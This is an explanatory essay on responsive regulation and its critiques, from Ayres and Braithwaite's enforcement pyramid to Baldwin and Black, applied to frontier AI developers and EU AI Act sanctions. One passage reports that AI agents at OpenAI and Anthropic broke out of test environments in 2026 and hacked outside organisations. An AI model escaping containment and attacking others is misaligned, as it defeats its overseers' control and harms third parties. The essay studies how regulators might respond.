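# Critiques and limits of responsive regulation when applied to advanced AI

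## How responsive regulation works and what it assumes

Responsive regulation is a theory of how a public agency should enforce rules against businesses. The agency starts with persuasion, gets harsher if the firm does not cooperate, and becomes milder again once it does. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the theory its standard form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), drawing much of their evidence from nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. A newer question is whether the method suits frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The answer depends on the conditions the method needs to work in any industry.

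### To punish or to persuade

By the end of the 1980s, the debate over regulation had stalled between two camps. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) describes one camp as wanting drastic deregulation because it thought rules held the economy back, and the other as wanting stricter monitoring and enforcement because it thought big industry had captured the regulators. Within this debate, people also disagreed about how to enforce rules. Some held that companies obey only when they face tough sanctions, and others that persuasion works. By Ayres and Braithwaite's account, most regulators favored persuasion and thought the academics were out of touch, while most academics favored punishment and thought the regulators were captured.

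Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors around, and he thought both schools were partly right. Some nursing homes took costly steps to comply even where the authority never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, managers told him it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. People like that stop trying if regulators treat them as crooks. Other firms treated any trust as a chance to save money.

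Punishment is also expensive, and a mine inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, and the state then writes ever more specific rules to close them. Officials have to rely on persuasion anyway where technology changes faster than they can rewrite the rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite take their rough picture of how firms comply from Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. Bowles estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat of punishing the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These figures are one official's impression and shouldn't be relied on, but they explain why the theory is mostly about how to keep the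 75 percent complying.

### The enforcement pyramid

Suppose an inspector finds a factory venting a toxic solvent. She explains the problem and asks the manager to fix it. Most cases should end there, which is why the base of the pyramid is wide. If nothing changes, she sends a warning letter. If the firm still doesn't comply, the penalties escalate from a civil fine to criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, and finally permanent revocation. Once the firm starts to comply, she returns to milder measures. The exact steps vary by industry. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this set might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking.

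The sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid work by what the literature calls incapacitation, which means taking away a firm's ability to do harm. Revoking a licence can therefore stop even a firm that doesn't weigh penalties against gains, whereas a fine works by changing how that comparison turns out.

Having many rungs gives an agency responses it can realistically use. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would not tolerate that for an ordinary breach, and the stations know this. An extremely severe law can therefore produce very little regulation. The middle rungs also discourage stalling. Firms often do better by dragging out negotiations than by complying at once, but they lose that advantage if the penalty grows while they stall.

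The most severe sanction, at the peak of the pyramid, is supposed to work mainly as a threat. Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that the taller the pyramid, the more cases would end at the bottom, and they called an agency that has severe powers but rarely uses them a "benign big gun". The idea came out of a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One cluster had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks, and hardly ever used them. But the data could not show which agencies were achieving their goals, as Ayres and Braithwaite admit, so the study does not establish that this approach works.

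A regulator's authority also depends on how severe its sanctions appear. British water-pollution inspectors, whose fines were trivial, kept their authority by bluffing about how terrible a prosecution would be. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered how long such a bluff would last in a more litigious country such as the United States.

### A pyramid for a whole industry

Besides the enforcement pyramid, which applies to a single firm, the book has a second pyramid for an entire industry. Its layers are kinds of regulation instead of penalties. At the base, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, the state ratifies them, and the state steps in when the firm fails to enforce them. Above that is command regulation with discretionary punishment, where the state imposes the rules and officials decide whether a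 breach deserves a penalty. At the top, the state punishes every breach automatically. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this last step to an army burning the bridges behind it, because the state can no longer back down.

Enforced self-regulation goes back to a 1982 article by Braithwaite. In *Regulatory Theory*, Colin Scott credits the article with recognising how much businesses contribute to regulation while keeping the state central in setting norms, monitoring and enforcing.

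The two pyramids are easy to confuse. A regulator moves up the enforcement pyramid when it suspends one company's licence, while a legislature moves up the industry pyramid when it replaces an industry's voluntary code with binding rules. The threat of binding rules is political and affects every company in the industry, so trade associations have a reason to discipline members who free-ride on the industry's good name.

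### Tripartism

Responsive regulation works best when officials and firms know each other well, but that is also how regulatory capture happens, where the regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The study of 96 agencies found less prosecution where an agency oversaw few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and where many inspectors had worked in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that such conditions encourage both cooperation and capture.

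The usual remedies for regulatory capture are to rotate inspectors and narrow their discretion, but both make cooperation harder. The book instead proposes tripartism, which gives a public interest group a legal role beside the regulator and the firm. The group has access to all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute if the regulator will not. In a unionised workplace, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, receive the report, and could take the company to court. The firm would then have to win over the union as well as the agency, and union members could replace a representative who betrayed their interests.

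Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism purely theoretical. They also accept that it fails where the weaker party has no information and no power base of its own. Legal rights alone would not be enough, so they want the state to pay for technical advisers.

### The game behind the theory

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, supplied the mathematics by treating enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat. The firm chooses whether to comply and the regulator chooses whether to trust it. With the numbers that game theorists usually use, the firm's payoffs are:

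| | Regulator trusts | Regulator is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm evades | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm evades, because evading earns it 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0, depending on what the regulator does. If they meet repeatedly, the regulator can play tit-for-tat, which means trusting the firm at first and then copying whatever the firm did last time. The weight the firm puts on the next encounter relative to the present one, w, lies between 0 and 1. It depends on how heavily the firm discounts future money and how likely it thinks another encounter is.

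A firm that always complies earns R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A firm that always evades gets T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w). A firm that alternates between evading and complying gets T, S, T, S and so on, which adds up to (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Compliance does at least as well as constant evasion when w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as well as alternation when w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). Scholz relies on a result by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that if neither of those plans beats compliance, no other plan does. So w has to reach the larger of the two fractions. With the numbers above, the fractions are 2/4 and 2/3, so the firm complies if the next encounter matters to it at least two thirds as much as this one.

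In Scholz's pollution example, the threshold is 0.5. He put the weight for an ordinary corporation, with a cost of capital of 20 percent, at about 0.8, so most firms should comply. Scholz treats slow detection as a longer round, and if the round stretches from one year to two, the weight drops from 0.8 to 0.64. That is still above the threshold in his example, but it is just below the threshold for the game in the table, where a firm that cheats every other round earns about 8.47 and a firm that always complies earns 8.33.

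The threshold depends heavily on the terms of the bargain, and the regulator's offers to cooperative firms can matter as much as its threats. In another of Scholz's examples, the threshold starts at 0.67. Raising the cost of cooperation from $9,400 to $9,550 increases the threshold to 0.92, while letting trusted firms comply in ways that are 10 percent cheaper lowers it to 0.23.

The firm in Scholz's model cares only about money, while many of the managers Braithwaite met had consciences, and tit-for-tat came out as the best policy for both. Ayres and Braithwaite took this agreement as a sign that the policy was robust. But Braithwaite himself pointed out that Scholz's model implicitly assumes the regulator and the firm are equally powerful.

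### What Braithwaite changed later

*Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) matched the layers of the pyramid to three kinds of firm. Dialogue suits firms that are willing to comply, and it can include restorative justice, where those responsible for a harm talk with the people affected about how to repair it. Deterrence suits firms that weigh the consequences of breaking the rules. Incapacitation is for firms that cannot comply, perhaps because nobody there is competent. For example, fining a nuclear plant manager who lacks the necessary engineering knowledge will not make him competent, so he has to be removed, and if the whole management is like that, the company should lose its licence. The 1992 book had already sketched most of this.

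The regulator starts with dialogue and learns what kind of firm it is dealing with by seeing which approaches fail, rather than classifying firms beforehand. Braithwaite presumes that dialogue should come first even for a nuclear operator whose breaches put thousands of lives at risk, though he would override that presumption for compelling reasons.

His other revision, networked escalation, was for regulators too weak to threaten anyone. At each step, the regulator adds allies instead of harsher penalties. These allies can be campaign groups, professional bodies, other companies or foreign agencies. A local human rights group might first shame a company on its own, then bring in Human Rights Watch and an embassy, then journalists and UN agencies. Braithwaite argues for it mainly from examples, and he notes that only actors with enough connections can do it.

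### What the tests found

There is less evidence for responsive regulation than its fame suggests. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) noted that much empirical work lies behind the theory's ideas, but that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. It is also unclear what a test should measure. Nielsen and Parker distinguish a tit-for-tat version of the theory from a restorative-justice version, and a result could support only one of them.

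Parker and Nielsen studied how businesses saw Australia's competition regulator and how they managed compliance. Seeing the agency as a deterrent threat had some influence on what businesses did. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also tended to have better compliance management and better attitudes, which fits the theory. But only a minority of businesses saw the agency as responsive, and the association may arise because firms that already take compliance seriously think better of their regulator.

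*Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement* comes closer to testing the method itself. In this quasi-experiment, officials worked at length with businesses that were evading sales tax and held back harsher measures depending on how much each business cooperated. The study reports a strong effect. Tax is an easier area in which to try this approach because the authority can count the money afterwards.

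A study of MBA students by Paternoster and Simpson, which Braithwaite cites, supports starting with persuasion. Where the students held personal moral codes, those codes predicted their intentions to break the law better than the threat of sanctions did, although sanctions mattered too. The study measured only stated intentions, and the students did not yet run companies. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists further studies in the theory's favour, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, but he helped develop the theory himself. On the whole, the research supports parts of the theory better than it supports the full process of moving up and down the pyramid.

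### The conditions

Six conditions follow from all this. Some are explicit in the book, and others are buried in Scholz's arithmetic.

Responsive regulation requires the regulator and the firm to deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once, such as a foreign company committing a single customs offence. A firm close to bankruptcy is a similar case, because it gives little weight to the future.

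The regulator must be able to observe what the firm does, since it cannot copy a move it has not seen. Scholz says that the firm has every incentive to cheat if the regulator never finds out.

The peak must be usable, and firms must believe that it is. That was the trouble with the television licence.

Escalation takes time because Ayres and Braithwaite want a patient regulator that gives plenty of warning and a fair chance to comply before each new step. Scholz adds that cooperation may never become stable if technology, laws and political leaders keep changing the payoffs.

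Responsive regulation assumes that someone has the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access to carry it out. Enforced self-regulation, for example, requires inspectors to judge a company's own safety plan. Braithwaite describes a factory inspector in a poor country who can check that dangerous machines have guards but may not have the training to judge such a plan.

Finally, responsive regulation assumes that the harm can be put right. This is an inference from the game, and Braithwaite's view of nuclear plants is in tension with it. Tit-for-tat lets a dishonest firm exploit the regulator's trust once before the regulator responds. In Scholz's pollution example, that means 50 extra tons of emissions in a year, which is harmful but tolerable. If the first breach could be a catastrophe, the regulator may not get a second round to respond. Baldwin and Black (2008) argue in *Really Responsive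 Regulation* that the regulator may then have to start near the top of the enforcement pyramid.

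## Baldwin and Black's critique, "Really Responsive Regulation"

The risk of catastrophe is the first of many objections to responsive regulation. Baldwin and Black, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, collected others' main criticisms of the enforcement pyramid, added evidence of their own and proposed an expanded version of the theory. They group the criticisms as policy, practical or principled. "Really Responsive Regulation" criticizes the theory in general, not its application to AI, and its cases come from farming, waste and, above all, fishing.

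### Firms that are not listening

The policy criticisms concern whether step-by-step escalation is a good plan even for a regulator free to follow it. Tit-for-tat assumes that the firm responds to the regulator. Often a firm cares far more about its competitors, or follows the habits of its sector, and then a warning letter changes little. Frontier developers racing each other to release models look like firms of this kind, though the paper doesn't mention them.

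Baldwin and Black conclude that starting every case with persuasion can waste money. If research shows that the firms causing a problem ignore advice, the regulator should start higher up the pyramid with them. Baldwin and Black limit this to cases where the research is cheap, which it may not be. Scholars have tried to sort firms by their reasons for breaking rules, but Braithwaite and his colleagues questioned, in a study of nursing homes, whether those reasons are distinct. Braithwaite's later matching of strategies to kinds of firm partly answers Baldwin and Black's objection. It also means giving up the assumption behind tit-for-tat that every firm is a rational actor.

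Coming back down the pyramid is harder than going up, because punishment damages the trust that persuasion needs. Defra, the UK environment department, had this problem when it tried to stop farmers from cultivating protected land without permission. It prosecuted under vague laws, the litigation turned acrimonious, and the National Farmers Union and farmers generally stopped cooperating. Officials then found it difficult to advise and educate farmers. Scholz's game leaves out this effect, because punishing one firm in it doesn't change how the others behave.

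The game also has only one regulator. In England, however, Defra, local authorities and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping, and three different bodies enforced the rules on cattle identification. A firm in that position may not know who is demanding what, or which regulator to listen to, and a threat works badly if the firm can't tell who is making it. Baldwin and Black call this confusion regulatory "white noise".

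### Regulators that do not escalate

Even if the plan is sound, the regulator may not carry it out. It may lack money, political support or enough information about how the firm responded last time, or it may fear the reaction from business. English fisheries officers, for example, would issue a written warning only if the evidence was likely to stand up in court, so a step near the base of the pyramid needed about as much proof as a prosecution. Legislatures often leave out the middle steps, or provide sanctions too small or too large to be useful.

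Under pressure from politicians or the press, a regulator's senior managers also sometimes decide to punish one type of offence harshly, and then a firm gains nothing by cooperating. US banking law similarly sets out which steps the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation should take once a bank's capital falls to particular levels, which leaves less room to respond to the bank's attitude.

Responsive regulation is meant as advice for agencies as they are, so a defender could only partly answer the critique by blaming these faults on agencies and legislatures and saying that better ones would escalate properly. Willingness to follow the theory also doesn't seem to be enough. Etienne pointed to several empirical studies in which enforcement did not go as the theory predicts, even where regulators tried to be responsive.

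### Cooperation and fairness

The criticisms of principle would remain even if the method worked. The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that the pyramid ties the regulator's response to the firm's cooperation instead of the seriousness of the breach. Under this approach, a company that causes widespread harm but cooperates is treated more mildly than one that commits a minor breach and refuses to cooperate. She argues that this puts effective compliance ahead of constitutional values such as proportionality and consistency.

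In *Responsive Excellence*, Braithwaite (2015) describes a case in which he now thinks he was wrong to argue for criminal charges. In the early 1990s, when he was a member of Australia's competition commission, major insurance companies were misrepresenting the policies they sold, some of which were totally useless. The worst abuses were in remote Aboriginal communities. Braithwaite thought the conduct was serious enough for criminal charges, but the commission chose dialogue, and executives spent days meeting the victims. One insurer, Colonial Mutual Life, compensated 2,000 policyholders and dismissed 80 officers and agents. After the publicity, a police union realised that another insurer had been defrauding its members, in a scheme that turned out to have 300,000 victims. Braithwaite changed his mind because a court would at best have fined Colonial Mutual a fraction of what it paid.

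That is a good answer on results, though it is one case told by a participant. It doesn't answer Yeung's objection about fairness. The commission took only a couple of individuals to court, and they were people who had refused to take part in the dialogue, which is the pattern Yeung objects to.

Consistency is a problem in day-to-day inspection as well. According to *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020), a review of the research, inspectors respond to a firm's past breaches, its apparent willingness to improve, how often they have dealt with it and their overall impression of it. They can therefore treat two firms differently for the same breach. Written guidelines would help, but Baldwin and Black warn that such guidelines can constrain the method with bureaucracy and settle important policy questions with little democratic scrutiny.

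Critics of tripartism, the book's remedy for regulatory capture, include Mendeloff, who reviewed the theory in 1993, and Scholz, whose game supports the theory. Mendeloff feared that public interest groups with legal powers would become "shadow regulators". People would dispute whom the groups represent, and adding a third party could produce deadlock. In a country as litigious as the United States, the trust the process needs might never develop.

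Braithwaite defends tripartism with a case about tobacco advertising. In the mid-1980s, after a complaint about the tobacco industry's claims on passive smoking, the competition commission's chair, a former tobacco company director, negotiated a corrective advertisement with the industry. The new advertisement was misleading too. A federation of consumer groups appealed, and a federal court became the first court anywhere to find that passive smoking was a danger to health. Risk managers around the world then began advising restaurants and workplaces to ban smoking. It's a strong example of an outside group correcting a regulator that had got too close to an industry. But the federation won by suing, which is the adversarial behaviour that critics expect, and it would have gone bankrupt if it had lost, a risk that a more cautious group would not have taken.

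### Rival repairs

Two other schools had already tried to improve the pyramid. Smart regulation, which Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair developed, gives it three sides: one for the state, one for trade associations and professions, and one for companies themselves. If the law provides no useful penalty, actors on another side, such as an industry body, can apply pressure. Baldwin and Black like the flexibility, but they point out that three sets of actors are harder to coordinate than one, and that responses still escalate along a single scale of severity.

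Risk-based regulation organises enforcement around risk scores rather than escalation. The regulator scores firms by how likely they are to break the rules and how much damage that would do, then sends its inspectors to the firms with the highest scores. A government review recommended this approach to all British regulators in 2005. Because the scores come from known risks, the approach can miss new risks, as well as small ones that add up. It may also be inefficient, since the riskiest site may be so expensive to make safer that the same money would reduce more risk elsewhere.

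### The grid

Baldwin and Black keep the idea of responding to how a firm behaves and add five more things to respond to.

The regulator should take account of a firm's attitudes and culture. Some firms care little about public shaming while others fear it more than a fine, so a pyramid with a fixed order of severity will be wrong for some of them. The regulator should also take account of its own institutional environment, meaning the laws, budgets, politics and other agencies that limit what it can do.

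Different tools also rest on different logics, or assumptions about why people behave as they do, so prosecution and education can undermine each other, as they did with the farmers. A regulator also has to assess the regime's performance against its goals, which requires some estimate of off-screen activity, the harmful conduct that it doesn't detect or that its rules don't cover. Lastly, it should respond to changes in any of these factors. The industry pyramid lets a state threaten tougher regulation, but Baldwin and Black complain that it offers no way to judge when tougher regulation is due.

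They then cross these elements with five tasks. The result is a large table of questions, of which these are examples:

| Task | Element | Question for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting bad conduct | Change | Could detection cope if goals, funding or firms' behaviour changed? |
| Responding with rules and tools | Logics of tools | Do the tools fit together or pull against each other? |
| Enforcing on the ground | Institutional environment | Do the agencies coordinate, and are their roles clear? |
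| Assessing results | Attitudes and culture | Do habits in the industry corrupt the data? |
| Modifying the approach | Performance | Do changes follow from evidence about what worked? |

The tasks affect each other. For example, a tough prosecution policy may deter some firms, but it can also stop others from volunteering information, which worsens both detection and assessment.

### English sea fishing

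Fishing shows why detection comes first. Boats move around, there are many places to land a catch, and inspection at sea is expensive. English regulators could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, so the quota system relied heavily on fishermen reporting their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. The National Audit Office's 2003 report, the source of most of these facts, found that the number of undetected infringements was "impossible to determine".

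A regulator can't respond tit-for-tat to a catch it doesn't detect. Even perfect compliance might not have saved the fish, because rules can lag behind new fishing methods. The pyramid focuses on whether firms comply, and Baldwin and Black think it neglects the gap between complying with the rules and achieving their goal.

The other rows of the grid help explain why detection was so poor. To stay within quota, fishermen sometimes had to throw dead fish back into the sea, which they regarded as unnatural. A system that depends on honest self-reporting works poorly when the people reporting think the rule is absurd. Responsibility was also split among Defra's inspectorate, twelve local committees, the Royal Navy and a private surveillance company, under a legal framework set by the European Union. The auditors found confusion about roles and some duplicate inspections.

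Assessment suffered as a result. The state of fish stocks is the obvious measure of success, but it depends on much besides enforcement. Officials instead counted inspections, port visits and prosecutions, and districts recorded infringements in different ways. Defra therefore couldn't tell whether its detection or enforcement was working, or whether it needed new tools. After the audit, it did add new tools, including more satellite surveillance and a requirement that larger vessels land their catch at particular ports.

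Baldwin and Black also use the grid to assess a reform, tradable fishing quotas. It prompts questions about the reform that an enforcement pyramid wouldn't. Detection might improve, because fishermen who own a valuable quota have a reason to report cheats, as reportedly happened in New Zealand and Iceland. But officials would need powers to check permits, "compliance" might mean one thing in the market and another in the older rules, and the market might lock in a pattern of fishing that later had to change.

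### A method or a checklist

The paper's own research, which Defra had requested, consists of fifty interviews with Defra staff between August and November 2005. They covered seven areas, including fisheries, pesticides and illegal dumping. The interviewees were policymakers, lawyers and field enforcers, so the account of how regulated businesses think is mostly second-hand. The research is good evidence that the problems exist, but it can't show that a regulator who used the grid would do better, because none had yet tried it.

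The grid is closer to a checklist than a method. It doesn't rank its questions by importance and has no rule for what to do when the answers conflict. "Are objectives clear?" appears in it seven times. The pyramid, whatever its faults, gives an inspector a next step. Baldwin and Black raise the worry that their approach is "too eclectic". They answer that the best regulatory approach depends on context, and that the grid shows where each one is weak. Random inspections, for instance, are good at detection, while risk scores are poor at it. They add that the grid prompts a regulator to consider whether to stop enforcing the current rules and switch to something else, such as a tax. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) applies the same elements and tasks to risk-based regulation, which suggests that the grid is most useful for diagnosing other people's methods.

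Baldwin and Black's answer on resources is weaker. They ask whether their approach is "a level of analysis too far" and reply that the consequences of not doing it may be huge, since the regulator would be operating blindly. That shows the analysis is valuable, but not that a poor agency can afford it. By their own account, agencies often lack the money for the surveys that would reveal how much they are missing. An agency can do some of the analysis cheaply, such as asking whether objectives are clear or whether two agencies are duplicating inspections. But estimating off-screen activity is expensive, and the rest of the analysis depends on it.

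### How much Braithwaite had already covered

Much of the proposal overlaps with Braithwaite's own work. Networked escalation already gave campaign groups and businesses a regulatory role, and Braithwaite noted in 2005 that agencies design different pyramids for different problems. Scott once criticised *Responsive Regulation* for its emphasis on the state but later substantially revised that criticism. In *Street-Level Meta-Strategies* (2021), Braithwaite describes the theory as a way of moving among strategies instead of picking the best one, which is close to what Baldwin and Black want.

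In *Responsive Excellence*, Braithwaite asks regulators to respond to the whole environment they work in and thinks the usual focus on risk is too narrow. For example, before the 2008 financial crisis, the FBI had reported an epidemic of mortgage fraud by 2004, but its leaders gave the cases low priority because each was small, and so missed the total scale of the fraud. Baldwin and Black make the same complaint about risk scores.

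Baldwin and Black still disagree with Braithwaite about measurement. Braithwaite would judge a regulator by the best stories of transformation it can tell. Defra could have told good stories about the illegal catches it found, but they would have left out the ones it missed. They also disagree about networks. Braithwaite hopes that many groups contesting each other's power will keep regulation honest, while Baldwin and Black expect that some groups will have undue influence, that information will be poor and that needed changes will stall. The evidence on fishing, at least, favours Baldwin and Black.

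### Black turns to AI

Eleven years later, Black addressed AI directly in a paper with Andrew Murray, a colleague at the London School of Economics. *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (Black and Murray, 2019) covers AI regulation in general, and its argument does not rest on a critique of the enforcement pyramid.

Black and Murray begin with the history of internet regulation, which they treat as a warning. In the 1990s, Western governments did not want to be the first to regulate a promising new technology. They passed separate laws on harms such as copyright infringement and hate speech, and left the structure of the industry alone. By about 2010, a handful of platforms were setting the rules for most online activity through their contracts with users. Black and Murray saw the AI debate going the same way, focusing on individual harms such as bias and paying little attention to risks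 to whole systems. The analogy is suggestive, but it rests on one case, and their own history includes technologies that states controlled early, such as radio. They also allow that governments might move faster this time because the harms of AI are clearer.

They are firmer about ethics codes, arguing that when a company's voluntary promise conflicts with its legal and commercial duties, the company follows the duties. Soft rules can work in some professions, but AI developers had no long-standing norms of good behaviour, no established way of turning principles into practice and no licensing body. The computer ethics debate of the 1980s and 1990s had faded once it became clear that ethics was too soft to control a valuable industry. This implies a problem for the self-regulatory base of the industry pyramid, though they do not draw that inference.

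Black and Murray want people to look beyond ethics codes and think of a regulatory system as six interacting elements: its goals and values, individual behaviour, organisational behaviour, what regulators know and understand, the tools they use, and trust and legitimacy. Like the 2008 grid, this is a framework for analysis, and they say it won't satisfy anyone looking for a set menu of solutions.

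Black and Murray are more definite about when regulation should begin. Where a harm falls on individuals and money can compensate for it, the government can usually wait and impose liability afterwards. Where the harm is irreparable, as with a dangerous drug, the producer needs a licence first. Where it is both irreparable and systemic, as with nuclear power, the state should control development as well as use. Black and Murray don't place any particular kind of AI in that last group, but if the most capable models belong there, a government would have to start near the top of the industry pyramid.

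They also doubted that existing regulators had the capacity to evaluate AI even within their own fields. They suggested that developers publish annual transparency reports as a first step. A regulator with no other information would depend on what developers report about themselves, much as Defra depended on the fishermen.

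## Whether sanctions on AI developers can be escalated and believed

A developer has more reason to report honestly if it expects to be punished for lying. Few writers have asked, in Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, whether any government can escalate sanctions against frontier developers and whether developers would believe the threat. Most of the answer is therefore inference from general criticisms of responsive regulation and from recent events.

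### Starting at the bottom of the pyramid

As Baldwin and Black argued about regulation in general, persuasion may be the wrong place to start if a breach could be catastrophic. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give reasons to think frontier AI is such a case. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, can appear in a model unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them. Once a model is in wide use, it is hard to stop people from misusing it. Capabilities also spread quickly to others, who can get around the original safeguards.

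A model's spread is hardest to reverse when its weights are open, because anyone can download, copy and run them. A regulator can order the developer to take the files down, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Incapacitating the company therefore doesn't prevent others from using the model. This matters only if the model is dangerous, which someone has to establish before the release because a warning letter afterwards is useless.

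In the game behind the theory, tit-for-tat also fails to sustain compliance if the gain from cheating is large enough. With the usual payoffs, the firm complies if w, the weight it gives the next encounter relative to this one, is at least two thirds. Suppose that the payoff for evading a trusting regulator is 6 instead of 5, perhaps because a developer that skips a safety test can release its model before its rivals do. The larger of Scholz's two fractions, (T − R)/(R − S), becomes (6 − 3)/(3 − 0), which is 1, so w would have to be at least 1. But firms always discount the future at least a little, which keeps w below 1.

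The firm now does best by evading every other round. It gets 6 and then 0, which averages the same 3 it would get by complying, but the 6 comes first. At w = 0.9, alternating is worth about 31.6 and complying 30.

A harsher regulator can fix this. If its harsh response lowers the firm's payoffs by one more unit, to S = −1 and P = 0, the threshold falls to 0.75. A high payoff from cheating is therefore a reason to strengthen penalties rather than give up on escalation. Scholz's condition contains only the firm's payoffs, so it does not cover catastrophe, which a firm could cause by mistake even if it had every reason to comply.

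Baldwin and Black cite a defence of persuasion by Murphy, who wrote about the Australian Tax Office. Murphy argues that persuasion should come first where possible because people comply voluntarily when they think the authorities are fair. But a tax office can usually collect the money late, so the argument applies poorly to irreversible harm. Braithwaite never treated his presumption in favour of dialogue as absolute, even for nuclear operators.

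Nuclear power also shows that strong controls and persuasion can coexist. An operator needs a licence before it starts, which places nuclear power high on the industry pyramid, but an inspector who finds a faulty procedure can still begin with a conversation. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a strong reason not to let frontier developers regulate themselves, but a much weaker reason to avoid persuasion when a licensed developer has a small fault to fix.

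In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested that governments might license the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development. By late 2026, the idea had made little headway in Europe or the United States. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, but not to get approval before release. California's SB 53 and the voluntary White House Accord don't require a licence either. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to licensing, since they require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register.

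A licence to release a model would come too late to prevent some harms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. Both incidents happened during tests, so only a licence that covered development would have applied. But neither was a catastrophe, and regulators still had a chance to respond afterwards.

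### Fines too small and bans too drastic

A regulator's top sanction can fail to deter companies because it is too small or because it is too drastic to be believed, and the AI Act may have both problems. Baldwin and Black report that British courts often set fines too low to deter calculating offenders, particularly small, itinerant operators with little reputation to lose. Other sanctions, such as revoking a major utility's licence or derecognising a political party, are so drastic that nobody believes the threat.

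The EU AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, look a lot like an enforcement pyramid. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers designed to escalate in sequence, starting with demands for documents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also evaluate a model. Under the current text of the Act's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

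The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It must take the developer's commitments into account, which rewards cooperation, and hear the developer before deciding. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

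These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, supervision had been "very cooperative", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

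According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January, but the Commission confirmed only the requests for information.

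So far this is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, but it has tested only the lower steps. The legal basis is also uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers question whether it covers models that escape during tests. If it doesn't, the size of the fine is irrelevant to incidents like these. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

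Where the Act does apply, the fine may still be too small. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment. Suppose skipping a safety evaluation earns a developer an extra $500 million, and the chance of punishment is 10 percent. The fine then has to exceed $5 billion to deter the developer. If fines are capped at 3 percent of turnover, only a company with a turnover above about $167 billion could face one that large.

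Anthropic is much smaller than that, and its growth makes the cap weaker still. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Four quarters at the earlier rate come to $5.6 billion, a rough estimate of its 2025 turnover. On that estimate, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be $168 million, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Even if its 2025 turnover was twice as high, the maximum would be less than two days' revenue.

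The table shows how the cap changes with the turnover used. The middle row adds up turnover for the first three quarters of 2026, calculated backwards from Nolan's quarterly growth rates.

| Turnover used | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 billion (a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2025) | $168 million | Even certainty is not enough |
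| $33 billion (first three quarters of 2026) | $1 billion | 50 percent |
| $68 billion (a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026) | $2 billion | 25 percent |

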